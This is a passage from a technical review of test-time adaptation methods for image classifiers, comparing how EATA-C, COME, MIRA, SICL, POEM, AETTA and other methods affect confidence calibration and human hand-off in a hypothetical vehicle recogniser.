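Errors in which the attacker forces a chosen label are the most likely to come with high confidence. In these tests, the attacker minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the chosen wrong label, which keeps falling after the prediction has flipped as the model becomes more certain of that label. Lasting damage could also produce confident errors if the poisoned updates cause Tent to collapse.

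Low confidence can also do harm. In the five-number example, MedBN leaves the untouched values so close together that a classifier relying on this channel would be close to guessing and would send nearly every input to a person. That would suit an opponent who wants to overwhelm the reviewers or make the operator switch the system off.

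## Can confidence be kept honest, or corrected afterwards, without labels?

Several methods lower the calibration error of adapted models without labels. Some change the adaptation objective, and on corrupted images they have cut ECE by up to about two thirds without losing accuracy. Others leave adaptation unchanged and replace the confidence scores it produces. Most of these treat a prediction as reliable if it stays the same under small changes to the image or the network, so they also treat consistently wrong predictions as reliable.

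### Training for agreement instead of certainty

EATA-C, which Tan and colleagues built from EATA, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Adaptation can fix uncertainty that comes from training on too few similar images, but not uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous image, such as one where snow hides most of the object. Entropy minimisation raises confidence in both cases.

EATA-C runs each selected image through the full network and through a sub-network that skips some layers at random. Let $\hat{y}$ be the full network's probabilities and $\hat{y}_{sub}$ the sub-network's. EATA-C mixes them into a target and trains the sub-network to match it:

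$$\hat{y}_{fuse} = \frac{\hat{y} + (1-p)\,\hat{y}_{sub}}{2-p}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = D_{KL}(\hat{y}_{sub}, \hat{y}_{fuse})$$

The constant $p$ sets the mixture. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. No gradient flows through $\hat{y}$, but the two networks share weights, so the full network changes too.

Suppose $p = 0$, the full network gives "truck" 0.95, and the sub-network gives it 0.73. The target is then 0.84, and the update raises the sub-network's confidence. If both give 0.73, the loss is zero, so the update doesn't raise the confidence, whereas Tent still would.

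A smaller second term depends on whether the two networks choose the same class:

$$C(x)\,H(\hat{y}_{sub}), \qquad C(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if they agree} \\ -1 & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

When they agree, the update lowers entropy as Tent does. When they disagree, it raises entropy, which lowers confidence.

In the ImageNet-C comparison described earlier, EATA-C cut EATA's ECE by about 60% on the ResNet-50 and 65% on the vision transformer, and raised accuracy by 1.1 and 4.1 points, respectively. It was the only adaptation method in that comparison to leave the transformer better calibrated than the source model. On ImageNet-R, EATA-C lowered ECE from the source model's 17.7% to 13.3% on the ResNet-50, and from 5.0% to 3.9% on the transformer.

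Tan and colleagues also tested the parts separately on the transformer, resetting it after each corruption:

| Objective | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| Entropy lowered or raised by agreement | 53.4% | 4.1% |
| Consistency loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ | 65.6% | 3.3% |
| Both | 65.9% | 2.5% |
| Full EATA-C | 65.9% | 3.3% |

The agreement rule halves Tent's ECE but does not improve accuracy, while the consistency loss improves both. The full method adds EATA's image filter and its penalty on changing important weights. The filter cuts the number of training steps by about a third but loses some of the calibration gain. Calibration also worsens over long runs, since the same method had an ECE of 5.1% when it ran without resets.

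The consistency loss is also less fragile than Tent's entropy loss. On Gaussian noise, it gave higher accuracy after 75 batches than Tent did after 300, and its performance stayed steady after convergence while Tent's deteriorated.

### Removing the reward for larger logits

Entropy minimisation can always lower its loss by enlarging the logits. *COME* changes the loss in two ways to prevent this. It first adds an option that softmax lacks, an uncertainty mass $u$ that belongs to no class. With $S = \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the mass on class $k$ and the uncertainty are

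$$b_k = \frac{e^{z_k} - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

and together they sum to one. These come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. $S$ plays the role of total evidence, so more evidence means less uncertainty. COME then minimises the entropy of all $K+1$ numbers. A model can lower this by becoming certain of one class or by moving nearly everything to $u$, which amounts to declining to classify.

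| Logits (truck, car) | Softmax confidence | Mass on truck | Mass on car | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.2, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 4.2, 3.2 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The last two rows have the same softmax confidence but very different uncertainty, because $u$ depends on the overall level of the logits. Ordinary training doesn't determine that level, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so it is doubtful that $u$ measures evidence in a conventionally trained network.

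The second change concerns the length of the logit vector. COME treats this length as a constant when it computes the gradient, so an update can turn the vector but gains nothing by lengthening it. If the length stays at $R$, the top logit can exceed the others by at most $R\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$, which limits confidence to

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-R\sqrt{K/(K-1)}}}$$

With two classes and logits of +0.5 and −0.5, $R$ is 0.71 and the limit is 0.73, which is the confidence the model already has. Confidence therefore stays low on images where the source model's confidence was low. *COME* proves a similar limit, but its proof uses a different formula for $u$ than the method does and assumes that all logits are positive. The length can still drift, because updating on one image changes the parameters used to classify every other image.

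The paper mainly reports accuracy and a false positive rate, which is the share of correct predictions flagged by a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the errors. This rate bears directly on hand-off. On ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a vision transformer, adding COME to Tent raised accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2% and lowered the rate from 70.1% to 66.5%. Adding it to SAR raised accuracy from 54.2% to 64.2% and lowered the rate from 66.7% to 63.8%.

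At these averages, a person would review about 840 of every 1,000 images with the source model, 820 with Tent and 780 with Tent and COME. Most of the improvement comes from having fewer errors to catch, and the remaining workload is still close to reviewing everything.

COME helped more when half of the images showed objects from unknown classes. In that setting, Tent's false positive rate was 68.3%, higher than the source model's 66.3%, and COME lowered it to 61.6%. With no unknown objects and milder noise, COME raised Tent's rate slightly, from 63.2% to 64.7%.

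In an ablation, the uncertainty mass alone left accuracy and the false positive rate almost unchanged, while fixing the length alone raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.9%. Using both raised it to 61.2%. The combination helped most on the worst corruption, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 51.7%.

The certainty regulariser in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2025) also uses logit size. It adjusts the confidence of the pseudo-labels the model trains on, based on the network's entropy and the length of its logit vector.

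### Perturbing the last layer

MIRA, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps entropy minimisation but gives less weight to images whose predictions change easily. For each batch it works as follows:

1. The network computes the features of each image once.
2. MIRA makes several copies of the last layer and adds random noise to the weights of each. Every copy classifies the same stored features.
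3. It measures how much the copies disagree about each image.
4. It minimises entropy with less weight on images where the copies disagree or the average prediction has low confidence.

The measure of disagreement is mutual information (MI). With $J$ copies, $p^{(j)}$ the prediction of copy $j$ and $\bar{p}$ their average,

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H(p^{(j)})$$

Suppose two copies of a model classify an object as a truck or a car. If both give "truck" 0.95, MI is zero. If one gives "truck" 0.95 and the other gives "car" 0.95, their average is an even split with entropy 0.69, while each copy has entropy 0.20, so MI is the difference, 0.49. If both copies are split evenly, MI is also zero. MI is therefore high when copies are confident but contradict each other, and zero when they are all unsure in the same way.

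Too little noise reveals nothing and too much makes every prediction look unstable, so MIRA tries several noise levels on each batch. It picks the smallest level at which MI has risen noticeably while most copies still choose the same class as their average prediction.

Kim and colleagues attached MIRA to existing methods on ImageNet-C:

| Base method and network | Accuracy, without → with MIRA | ECE, without → with MIRA |
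|---|---|---|
| Tent, ResNet-50 | 36.6% → 39.5% | 4.8% → 3.6% |
| SAR, ResNet-50 | 36.7% → 39.3% | 3.6% → 2.9% |
| EATA, ResNet-50 | 40.0% → 43.2% | 5.5% → 5.3% |
| ROID, ResNet-50 | 44.9% → 45.4% | 7.6% → 3.8% |
| Tent, vision transformer | 42.0% → 45.2% | 11.4% → 5.3% |

The gains are consistent, but they don't fix a badly miscalibrated model. When Tent made ten updates per batch with CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, MIRA lowered ECE only from 36.3% to 33.6%.

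The weighting accounts for only a small part of the gain. On a ResNet-34, the noisy-copy objective without weights reached 36.4% accuracy and an ECE of 4.4%, while the full method reached 37.0% with the same ECE. When Kim and colleagues gave both versions updates of the same size, the weights added 0.28 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 0.04 on CIFAR-100-C. Most of the gain probably comes from averaging over noisy copies, which softens predictions near a boundary.

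Softening can go too far and make a model underconfident. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that was already fairly well calibrated. With MIRA and Tent, its accuracy was 37.3% but its average confidence was 33.0%. Its ECE was 5.1%, hardly better than the source model's 5.8%.

MIRA's calibration also depends on settings that nobody can tune in the field. On CIFAR-100-C, changing its two thresholds moved accuracy by only 0.16 points, but ECE ranged from 2.9% to 6.8%. The upper end is about the ECE Tent had without MIRA on one of the networks. On ImageNet-C, testing fewer noise levels raised ECE by 4.3 points. MIRA takes 1.8 times as long as the source model and needs 3.7 times the memory, while Tent takes 1.2 times as long.

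### The lowest ECE came from the worst adapted model

If disagreement is a sign of unreliable predictions, training the model to remove it might make the predictions more reliable. Kim and colleagues tried this on the ResNet-34 by minimising only MI.

| Objective | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 34.2% | 40.5% | 6.4% | 3.46 |
| Minimise MI only | 29.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% | 3.82 |
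| Full MIRA | 37.0% | 39.9% | 4.4% | 3.24 |

Minimising MI gave the lowest ECE in the experiment, 0.037 (3.7%), so choosing a method by ECE would have selected it, even though it had the lowest accuracy and worst NLL of any adapted model. It made 44 more mistakes per 1,000 images than Tent and 72 more than full MIRA.

The formula suggests this happens because MI is zero both when every copy is sure of the same class and when every copy is equally unsure, so the objective does little to make the model separate the classes.

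EATA-C also trains for agreement, and its accuracy rises sharply, probably because it trains a weakened network to match the predictions of a stronger one, which it can learn from. MIRA's noisy copies all use the same features, and none of them provides a better target than the others.

### Why one temperature fails

The alternative is to let adaptation run and correct its confidence afterwards. The standard correction, temperature scaling, needs a suitable temperature. Suppose a group of two-class predictions all have logit gap $m$, and a fraction $a$ of them are correct. Dividing the gap by $T$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, and this equals $a$ when

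$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

The right temperature therefore depends on the size of the logits, which adaptation changes, and on the accuracy, which the weather changes. For the vehicle recogniser:

| State | Logit gap | Accuracy | Right temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, source model | 2.9 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Fog, source model | 2.9 | 73% | 2.9 |
| Clear weather, logits doubled by Tent | 5.8 | 95% | 2.0 |
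| Fog, logits doubled by Tent | 5.8 | 73% | 5.8 |

A temperature of 1.0, fitted in clear weather before deployment, gives a confidence of 0.997 in the last state, where 27% of predictions are wrong. Without labels, the operator can measure the logit gap but not the accuracy, so every correction that works without labels is in effect a way to guess the accuracy.

### Estimating the temperature, and averaging with dropout

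*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* compares three substitutes for a fixed temperature.

TransCal, a method from 2020, keeps labelled source data and reweights it to resemble the new conditions. Under covariate shift, the average of any loss $\ell$ over new inputs equals a weighted average over source inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

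TransCal uses such weights to estimate the calibration error under the new conditions and chooses its temperature accordingly. The equation holds only if the source data covers the new inputs. If the new inputs are foggy and the source data contains only five foggy images, those five get nearly all the weight. The system also has to keep labelled source data, which fully test-time adaptation assumes it doesn't have.

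PseudoCal needs no source data. It uses Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, to build an artificial test set, and fits the temperature to the blends. The test images have no labels, so PseudoCal uses the model's own predictions instead. If the model classifies every car in fog as a truck, the artificial labels contain the same mistake.

Monte Carlo dropout classifies each image several times, each time with a random share of the neurons switched off, and averages the predictions. These tests used 20 passes with 30% of the neurons off. The method corrects confidence separately for each image, because averaging gives low confidence to images on which the passes disagree. However, according to the paper, switching off neurons at random can remove the features that identify the object, and the averaged prediction may be less accurate.

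### Agreement across altered styles

The paper's own method is Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL). It assumes that an image has content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. A reliable prediction should therefore survive a change of style. SICL takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel in the network's first layer as the style. It adds random noise to both and rebuilds the features $f$:

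$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

The rest of the network then classifies the altered features. SICL repeats this 20 times and computes $\gamma_{style}$, the share of altered versions that keep the original predicted label.

A collapsed model would keep the same label under any change. To catch this, SICL also makes versions that keep the style but distort the content, and computes the share $\gamma_{content}$ that keep the label. Its confidence is

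$$c = (1 - \gamma_{content})\,\gamma_{style}$$

If 18 of 20 style versions keep the label "truck" and 16 of 20 distorted versions lose it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either.

By this formula, SICL suits problems with many classes better than problems with few. A heavily distorted image keeps its label by chance about one time in $K$. This hardly matters with 100 classes, but with two it limits confidence to about 0.5. A recogniser that only separates military from civilian vehicles would then send every detection to a person. The appendix lists a "sensitivity" setting that isn't in the formula and might change this. The tests used at least ten classes.

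A test of the central assumption averaged over 20 altered versions of each CIFAR-10-C image. Distorting the content gave more than four times the calibration error of altering the style. Changing the style in the network's last block instead of its first also worked much worse, probably because deep layers encode content in the same statistics as style.

The assumption may fail for some sensors. In an infrared image, an object's overall brightness may be the evidence that its engine is running. The hypothetical recogniser in the fog example told trucks from cars by the level of a single channel, which SICL would treat as style.

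### How the corrections compare

The table gives mean ECE over 12 combinations of method and network, with five adaptation methods on each of two ResNets and two on a vision transformer. In the fixed stream, one corruption lasts for the whole test, while in the changing stream, corruptions alternate in runs of varying length.

| Test | Fixed temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Dropout | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
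| CIFAR-10-C, fixed | 21.9% | 44.8% | 13.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 18.3% | 48.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, fixed | 13.8% | 22.6% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 44.4% | 37.3% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-C, fixed | 17.4% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-C, changing | 15.4% | 18.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

SICL has the lowest average in every row, and by the researchers' count it was best in 63 of the 72 individual cases. Most of the exceptions involve SAR. For example, on the fixed CIFAR-10-C stream, PseudoCal gave SAR on a ResNet-50 an ECE of 5.2%, against 7.5% for SICL. TransCal also did better than SICL with Tent on a ResNet-101 and ImageNet-C (11.0% against 13.6%).

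The average ECE of 44.4% for a fixed temperature on the changing CIFAR-100-C stream is the most striking figure, but we would not treat it as typical. It is high because of the ResNets, whose ECE was between 45% and 61%, while the transformer's was below 10%. In one case accuracy was 43.7% and ECE was 55.3%, so if the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 99%. A temperature fitted on source data should be the same for both streams, yet the average ECE on the fixed stream was only 13.8%. The changing order of the corruptions seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

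The ImageNet-C rows may also be unreliable because 10 of the 12 fixed-temperature values are identical in the fixed and changing streams, which looks like a copying error.

The comparison also leaves out the model's uncorrected confidence, so it shows that SICL beats other corrections but not how much any of them improves on no correction. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, Tent had an uncorrected ECE of 8.5% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Tent's ECE with SICL on the same type of network is 10.0%. These numbers don't show that SICL made calibration worse, because the source weights differ and SICL's ECE is averaged over small batches, which inflates it. However, the size of SICL's benefit is uncertain.

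SICL saves memory because it needs no training steps. But it alters the first layer, so almost the whole network has to run again for each version, which means up to 40 times with 20 versions of each kind. With five versions of each kind, ECE was still below 10%.

### When the model is consistently wrong

EATA-C, MIRA, dropout and SICL all rely on agreement among perturbed predictions. Correct predictions tend to be more stable, but wrong ones can be stable too. In the fog example with stored statistics, the cars have a normalised value of +0.5, and the model labels them "truck" with a confidence of 0.81. A hand-off threshold of 0.85 sends them all to a person.

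Suppose a correction replaces that confidence with the share of perturbed versions that keep the label, and the perturbations shift the normalised value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. A car changes label only if the shift is below −0.5, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Its confidence therefore rises from 0.81 to more than 0.99, and every mislabelled car now goes undetected. This happens because the fog moved the cars' values well past the decision boundary, and small perturbations only reveal predictions close to it.

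Where the perturbation enters the network also limits which errors it can detect. MIRA perturbs only the last layer and reuses the same features, so it can't detect when those features are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully correct severe problems in the features. SICL scales its noise by how much the channel means vary within the batch. That variation is small in a convoy of near-identical vehicles, so the altered versions would agree whether or not the label is right. The changing stream in SICL's tests groups inputs by corruption but not by class.

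The methods differ more clearly when a model collapses. If it labels everything "truck" with certainty, the copies in MIRA and the two networks in EATA-C agree completely, so neither method's agreement signal would reveal the problem. SICL's content check would reveal it, because every distorted image keeps its label, so $\gamma_{content}$ is 1 and the confidence drops to zero. The system then passes every case to a person. In the SICL paper's ablation on CIFAR-100-C, the content check lowered ECE for every adaptation method, although those models had not necessarily collapsed. According to the paper, calibration can't repair a collapsed model's predictions.

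*COME* comes closest to testing collapse. It ran a vision transformer through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence without resets. SAR with its usual entropy loss collapsed on frost and had 0.1% accuracy on fog, where its false positive rate reached 100%. With COME's loss, SAR had 72.2% accuracy on fog, and its average accuracy over the sequence was 65.1% instead of 30.4%. The run left out SAR's recovery step, which normally restores a failing model, so the difference would be smaller in practice. The experiment shows that COME can help prevent collapse, but not whether it can correct the confidence of a model that has already collapsed.

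The experiments above test corruptions, artistic styles and unrelated objects, but an attacker's inputs are harder to handle. SICL was good at spotting unrelated objects, and using it to filter out handwritten digits mixed into a CIFAR-10-C stream raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.4%. Poisoned images can look much more like ordinary ones, and they damage the prediction for another, unaltered image. If the perturbed versions of that image are normalized with the same poisoned batch statistics, they share the same bias and will probably agree on the wrong label.

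### What no correction can recover

Agreement is only one possible signal, but every method that uses no labels has the same limit. Imagine two sites where the camera records identical images, so the same model produces identical outputs. At the first site, 95% of the vehicles the model calls trucks are trucks. At the second, only 60% are, because some are decoys that the camera can't distinguish from trucks. A method without labels has the same information at both sites, so it must give the same confidence, which will be wrong by at least 17.5 percentage points at one of them.

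Covariate shift assumes that an image's correct label never changes, which rules out this case. TransCal's reweighting depends on that assumption, and unlabelled images can't confirm it. Even when it holds, the labelled source data provides little information about images unlike any in the training set, the images on which a deployed system most needs a correction.

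## How can a deployed system tell that its adapted confidence can no longer be trusted?

A deployed system can't tell from its confidence alone, because adaptation can raise confidence whether or not the model has improved. Several monitors instead use other signals that don't require labels for the incoming data, such as a drift in entropy or disagreement between perturbed copies of the model. In tests, they detect collapse and large losses of accuracy fairly well. There is much less evidence that they detect overconfidence when accuracy stays the same, though such overconfidence is enough to make a hand-off threshold ineffective.

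### The 1,000 detections after sharpening

In the example of 1,000 detections, doubling the logits raises every confidence to about 0.88 or 0.997, above the hand-off threshold of 0.85. No detections are then sent to a person for review, so 138 errors go unseen instead of 30. Accuracy stays at 86.2%, but average confidence rises from 86.2% to 95.0%.

Average confidence can't show whether a system's adapted confidence is still trustworthy, because a recogniser that had really reached 95% accuracy could have the same average. An alarm for falling confidence would not go off here, because confidence rose. An alarm for rising confidence would also go off when the fog lifts or when adaptation corrects mistakes.

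In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between average confidence and true accuracy in each batch after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10-C, with the model reset after each corruption, the gap averaged 6.4 points across six adaptation methods. Tent and EATA failed on a continual CIFAR-100-C stream, where the gap was 58 points for Tent and 77 for EATA.

### Betting on a change in entropy

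Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, combine a drift test with an adaptation method, which they call POEM:

1. Before deployment, the source model classifies held-out unlabelled source images, and POEM records the distribution $F_s$ of their entropies.
2. For each new image, POEM computes $u = F_s(H)$, the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
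3. POEM bets imaginary money, starting with 1 unit, that $u$ will be above or below 0.5. Its wealth $S$ after image $j$ is

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\bigl(1 + \epsilon_j (u_j - 0.5)\bigr)$$

4. The stake $\epsilon_j$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images. If the entropies still follow $F_s$, the bets are fair, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.
5. POEM uses the stake to compute a target entropy $\tilde{H}$ that fits the source distribution better, and takes a gradient step on $\frac{1}{2}(H - \tilde{H})^2$.

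This test would detect the doubled logits quickly. Suppose the recorded entropies cluster around 0.20 for the confident 60% of detections and 0.58 for the rest. Sharpening lowers them to about 0.02 and 0.37, so $u$ is about 0 for the confident detections and 0.6 for the others. With a stake of −1, wealth grows by half on each confident detection and shrinks by a tenth on each of the others, passing 20 after about 15 detections. The target entropies are then close to the original 0.20 and 0.58, so the update reduces the excess confidence, which Tent would not do.

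The guarantee limits only the chance of a false alarm when the entropy distribution has not changed, and doesn't cover accuracy or calibration. Bar and colleagues note that a change in the mix of classes can trigger the test without any covariate shift, so a convoy might trigger it.

The test can also miss overconfidence. Suppose a recogniser's accuracy and confidence are both 95% in clear weather, but its accuracy in fog is 73% even after adaptation. Matching its entropies in fog to those in clear weather pushes its confidence back to 95%, which is 22 points too high, and the test detects no drift. Entropy matching keeps confidence accurate only if adaptation fully restores accuracy.

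On ImageNet-C at severity 5, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. With a ResNet-50, POEM was only slightly more accurate than EATA (38.9% against 38.6%). Bar and colleagues' calibration result is for undistorted ImageNet images, where POEM barely changed ECE while the entropy-minimising methods tended to raise it. This supports using POEM when conditions may not have changed, but it doesn't show that POEM's confidence is accurate in fog.

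### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

AETTA estimates the adapted model's accuracy with dropout. It classifies each batch once normally and ten times with dropout, then counts how often the dropout predictions differ from the normal one. If the share of dropout predictions that are "truck" equals the chance that the object is a truck, one dropout prediction should differ from another as often as it differs from the true label, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

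An overconfident model breaks this assumption, because its copies agree on wrong answers. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement rate by a correction that grows as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes:

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{E_{avg}}{E_{max}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement rate}$$

$E_{avg}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and $E_{max}$ is its highest possible value. When predictions are spread evenly across the classes, the correction is 1.

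Doubling the logits doesn't change which class any copy chooses. On a balanced stream, AETTA's accuracy estimate would therefore stay the same while average confidence rose by 8.8 points, and comparing the two numbers could reveal the sharpening. However, that gap is close to AETTA's own error, which on the continual streams averaged 6.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2 on ImageNet-C. Where adaptation failed, AETTA estimated accuracy far better than average confidence did, and its errors on CIFAR-100-C were 5.9 points for Tent and 4.2 for EATA.

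The correction can overestimate error when most inputs belong to one class, because the average prediction is concentrated on that class, as it would be if the model had collapsed. If 90% of the average prediction is on "truck" because 90% of the vehicles are trucks, the correction factor is 9.7. A disagreement rate of 2% then becomes an estimated error of 19%, even if the model is almost always right.

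The estimate becomes unstable in a severe collapse. If every copy gives the same answer for every image, the disagreement rate and the estimated error are both zero. But if the average prediction puts 99% of its probability on "truck", one disagreement among the 640 comparisons in a batch of 64 gives an estimated error above 100%. Lee and colleagues got good results on failing models, so dropout probably produces some disagreement in practice. Even so, an operator should treat an estimated error of exactly zero as a warning.

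### Counting predictions that change

Weighted flips, the method that Press and colleagues propose in *The Entropy Enigma*, uses the adaptation itself as a test. Entropy minimisation pulls features into tighter clusters, so it should change few predictions if the features were already well clustered. The method works as follows:

1. The source model classifies the first 1,000 images, and the method records each prediction and its confidence percentile.
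2. RDumb, the method with scheduled resets, adapts the model for 1,000 updates.
3. The adapted model classifies the same 1,000 images again.
4. The method adds up the confidence percentiles of all the images whose label changed. A change in a confident prediction therefore counts for more.
5. A curve fitted on labelled images converts the total $x$ into an accuracy in per cent:

$$f(x) = 0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66$$

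A total of 0 gives 75.7%, and a total of 100 gives 47.3%. The curve came from the ImageNet validation images and a few corruptions kept out of the main test, so a vehicle recogniser would need its own curve.

Over 23 datasets, the new method's average error was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method and 26.02 for average confidence. Its largest error was 21.61 points, on ImageNet-A. Average confidence was off by 99.9 points on one set of images altered to fool classifiers, where the model was almost certain and almost always wrong.

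Its use as an alarm is limited because it estimates the source model's accuracy on the new images, so it reflects how hard the conditions are rather than how well the adapted model performs. It is also slow, because 1,000 updates of 64 images each require more than half an hour of video at 30 frames per second. Pure sharpening would leave the estimate unchanged because it changes no labels.

### Testing whether the error has risen

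Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test directly whether an adapting model makes more errors than the source model did on its original data. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a tolerance, normally five points.

Without labels, the monitor has to infer errors from uncertainty, defined as one minus confidence. It stores 1,000 labelled source images and runs them through the adapted model to find the uncertainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Then

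$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{share of new predictions above the threshold} - \text{false flags on source data}$$

A false flag is a correct prediction whose uncertainty is above the threshold. In the original 1,000 detections, the threshold flags the 400 at confidence 0.73, of which 292 are correct. Subtracting these false flags gives a lower bound on the error of 40.0% − 29.2% = 10.8%, compared with a true error of 13.8%. After sharpening, the old threshold flags nothing, so the bound is useless. A refitted threshold flags the same 400 detections and gives 10.8% again. Schirmer and colleagues refit the threshold at every step because Tent lowers uncertainty over time.

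In this example, the hand-off fails even though the monitor works as designed. The error rate hasn't changed, so no alarm goes off. Schirmer and colleagues also track the Brier score, which is sensitive to calibration. Sharpening raises it by 0.0103 here, just over their tolerance of 0.01, so an alarm that allows for sampling error would go off only after a very long stream.

Real losses of accuracy are easier to detect. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it didn't go off on undistorted images. To test for collapse, Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very high learning rate until it gave every image the same class. The alarm went off shortly afterwards, probably because the stored source images make the collapse detectable.

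The limits are substantial:

- The guarantee covers false alarms, which have up to a 20% chance of ever occurring at their settings. It doesn't promise that the monitor will detect a failure.
- It depends on the threshold separating right from wrong about as reliably on the new data as on the source data. This held in nearly all their tests, but nobody can check it without labels.
- Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer, and they had to replace it with a distance between features.
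- The monitor averages over the whole deployment, so a late failure shows slowly. If a model runs for 1,000 batches at 14% error and then jumps to 50%, the average takes about 160 more batches to rise by five points, even with labels.

### Prediction sets instead of a single confidence

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It scores each labelled calibration example by how little probability the model gave the true class, then finds the threshold that 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. A system could pass the input to a person whenever the set has more than one class.

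For the original 1,000 detections, the rule includes every class with a probability of at least 0.27. The 600 confident detections get one class and the other 400 get both, so the same detections are handed off for review as before. After sharpening, the less likely class has a probability of about 0.12 or less, so every set has one class, no detections are reviewed, and the sets contain the right answer only 86.2% of the time. The guarantee assumes that calibration data and new data are alike, but adaptation has changed the model since calibration.

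*Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) treats this loss of coverage as the main obstacle and tries to compensate for it during adaptation. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on new images, using the model's own predictions as labels and mixing in random labels where the model is uncertain. On three small image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger, so a person would have more to review. A collapsed model would be confident in its wrong labels, so the method would mix in few random ones.

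Computing a new threshold for each input can also be slow. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that an earlier method that does this took 1.5 seconds per input with 300 calibration examples and 30 seconds with 1,000.

### What each monitor needs and misses

| Monitor | Needs in advance | Tracks | Sharpening with no change in accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
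| POEM's drift test | entropies from unlabelled source images | entropy distribution | detects it if conditions are otherwise unchanged | should detect it, since entropies fall towards zero |
| AETTA | nothing beyond a few settings | adapted model's accuracy | only by comparison with average confidence | worked in tests, but zero disagreement gives zero error |
| Weighted flips | a curve fitted on labelled images | source model's accuracy | misses it | detects it only if the collapse changes labels during the measurement |
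| Risk monitor | 1,000 labelled source images | rise in error or Brier score | misses it, or detects it very slowly | detected it in one test |
| Conformal sets | labelled calibration images | coverage | misses it if the threshold is old | misses it if the threshold is old |

Poisoning is harder to detect because all of these monitors depend on averages. An attack like the one by Wu and colleagues, which flips one chosen label and leaves the rest of the batch almost untouched, would hardly change any of these signals. An attacker could also feed in strange images to set off alarms deliberately. If each alarm resets the model, the attacker can keep it from adapting at all.

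A small random audit avoids most of these problems. Suppose a person labels 100 of the 1,000 sharpened detections, chosen at random regardless of confidence. If the stated confidences were accurate, about 5 of the 100 would be wrong, and the chance of finding ten or more errors would be only 3%. At the true error rate, that chance is about 90%. The audit would have to run on a fixed schedule, because a hand-off system normally gets its labels from reviewed cases, and no cases are sent for review once every detection clears the threshold.

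### Options for the hand-off

A system can protect its threshold by taking labels from the adapted model and confidence from a frozen copy of the source model. In the sharpened example, this sends the original 400 detections to a person again. The experiment by Liang and colleagues with TPT and zero-shot CLIP gives this approach some support. The source model's confidence is less reliable on corrupted images, where that model is often overconfident too.

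Sending a case to a person whenever the adapted model and the frozen copy disagree would also create extra work when adaptation succeeds. In the fog example, the frozen copy labels the cars "truck" at a confidence of 0.81, so a person would review every car that the adapted model had labelled correctly. But collapse and poisoning don't affect a frozen copy that uses its stored statistics, so this rule would catch many of the errors they cause. It requires storing and running a second network.

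Refitting the threshold takes less memory. The procedure of Schirmer and colleagues already refits its alarm threshold, and in the sharpened example the same refitting would put the hand-off threshold between 0.88 and 0.997. The stored images show how the update changed the model's confidence on clear-weather scenes, but not how often the model is wrong in fog.

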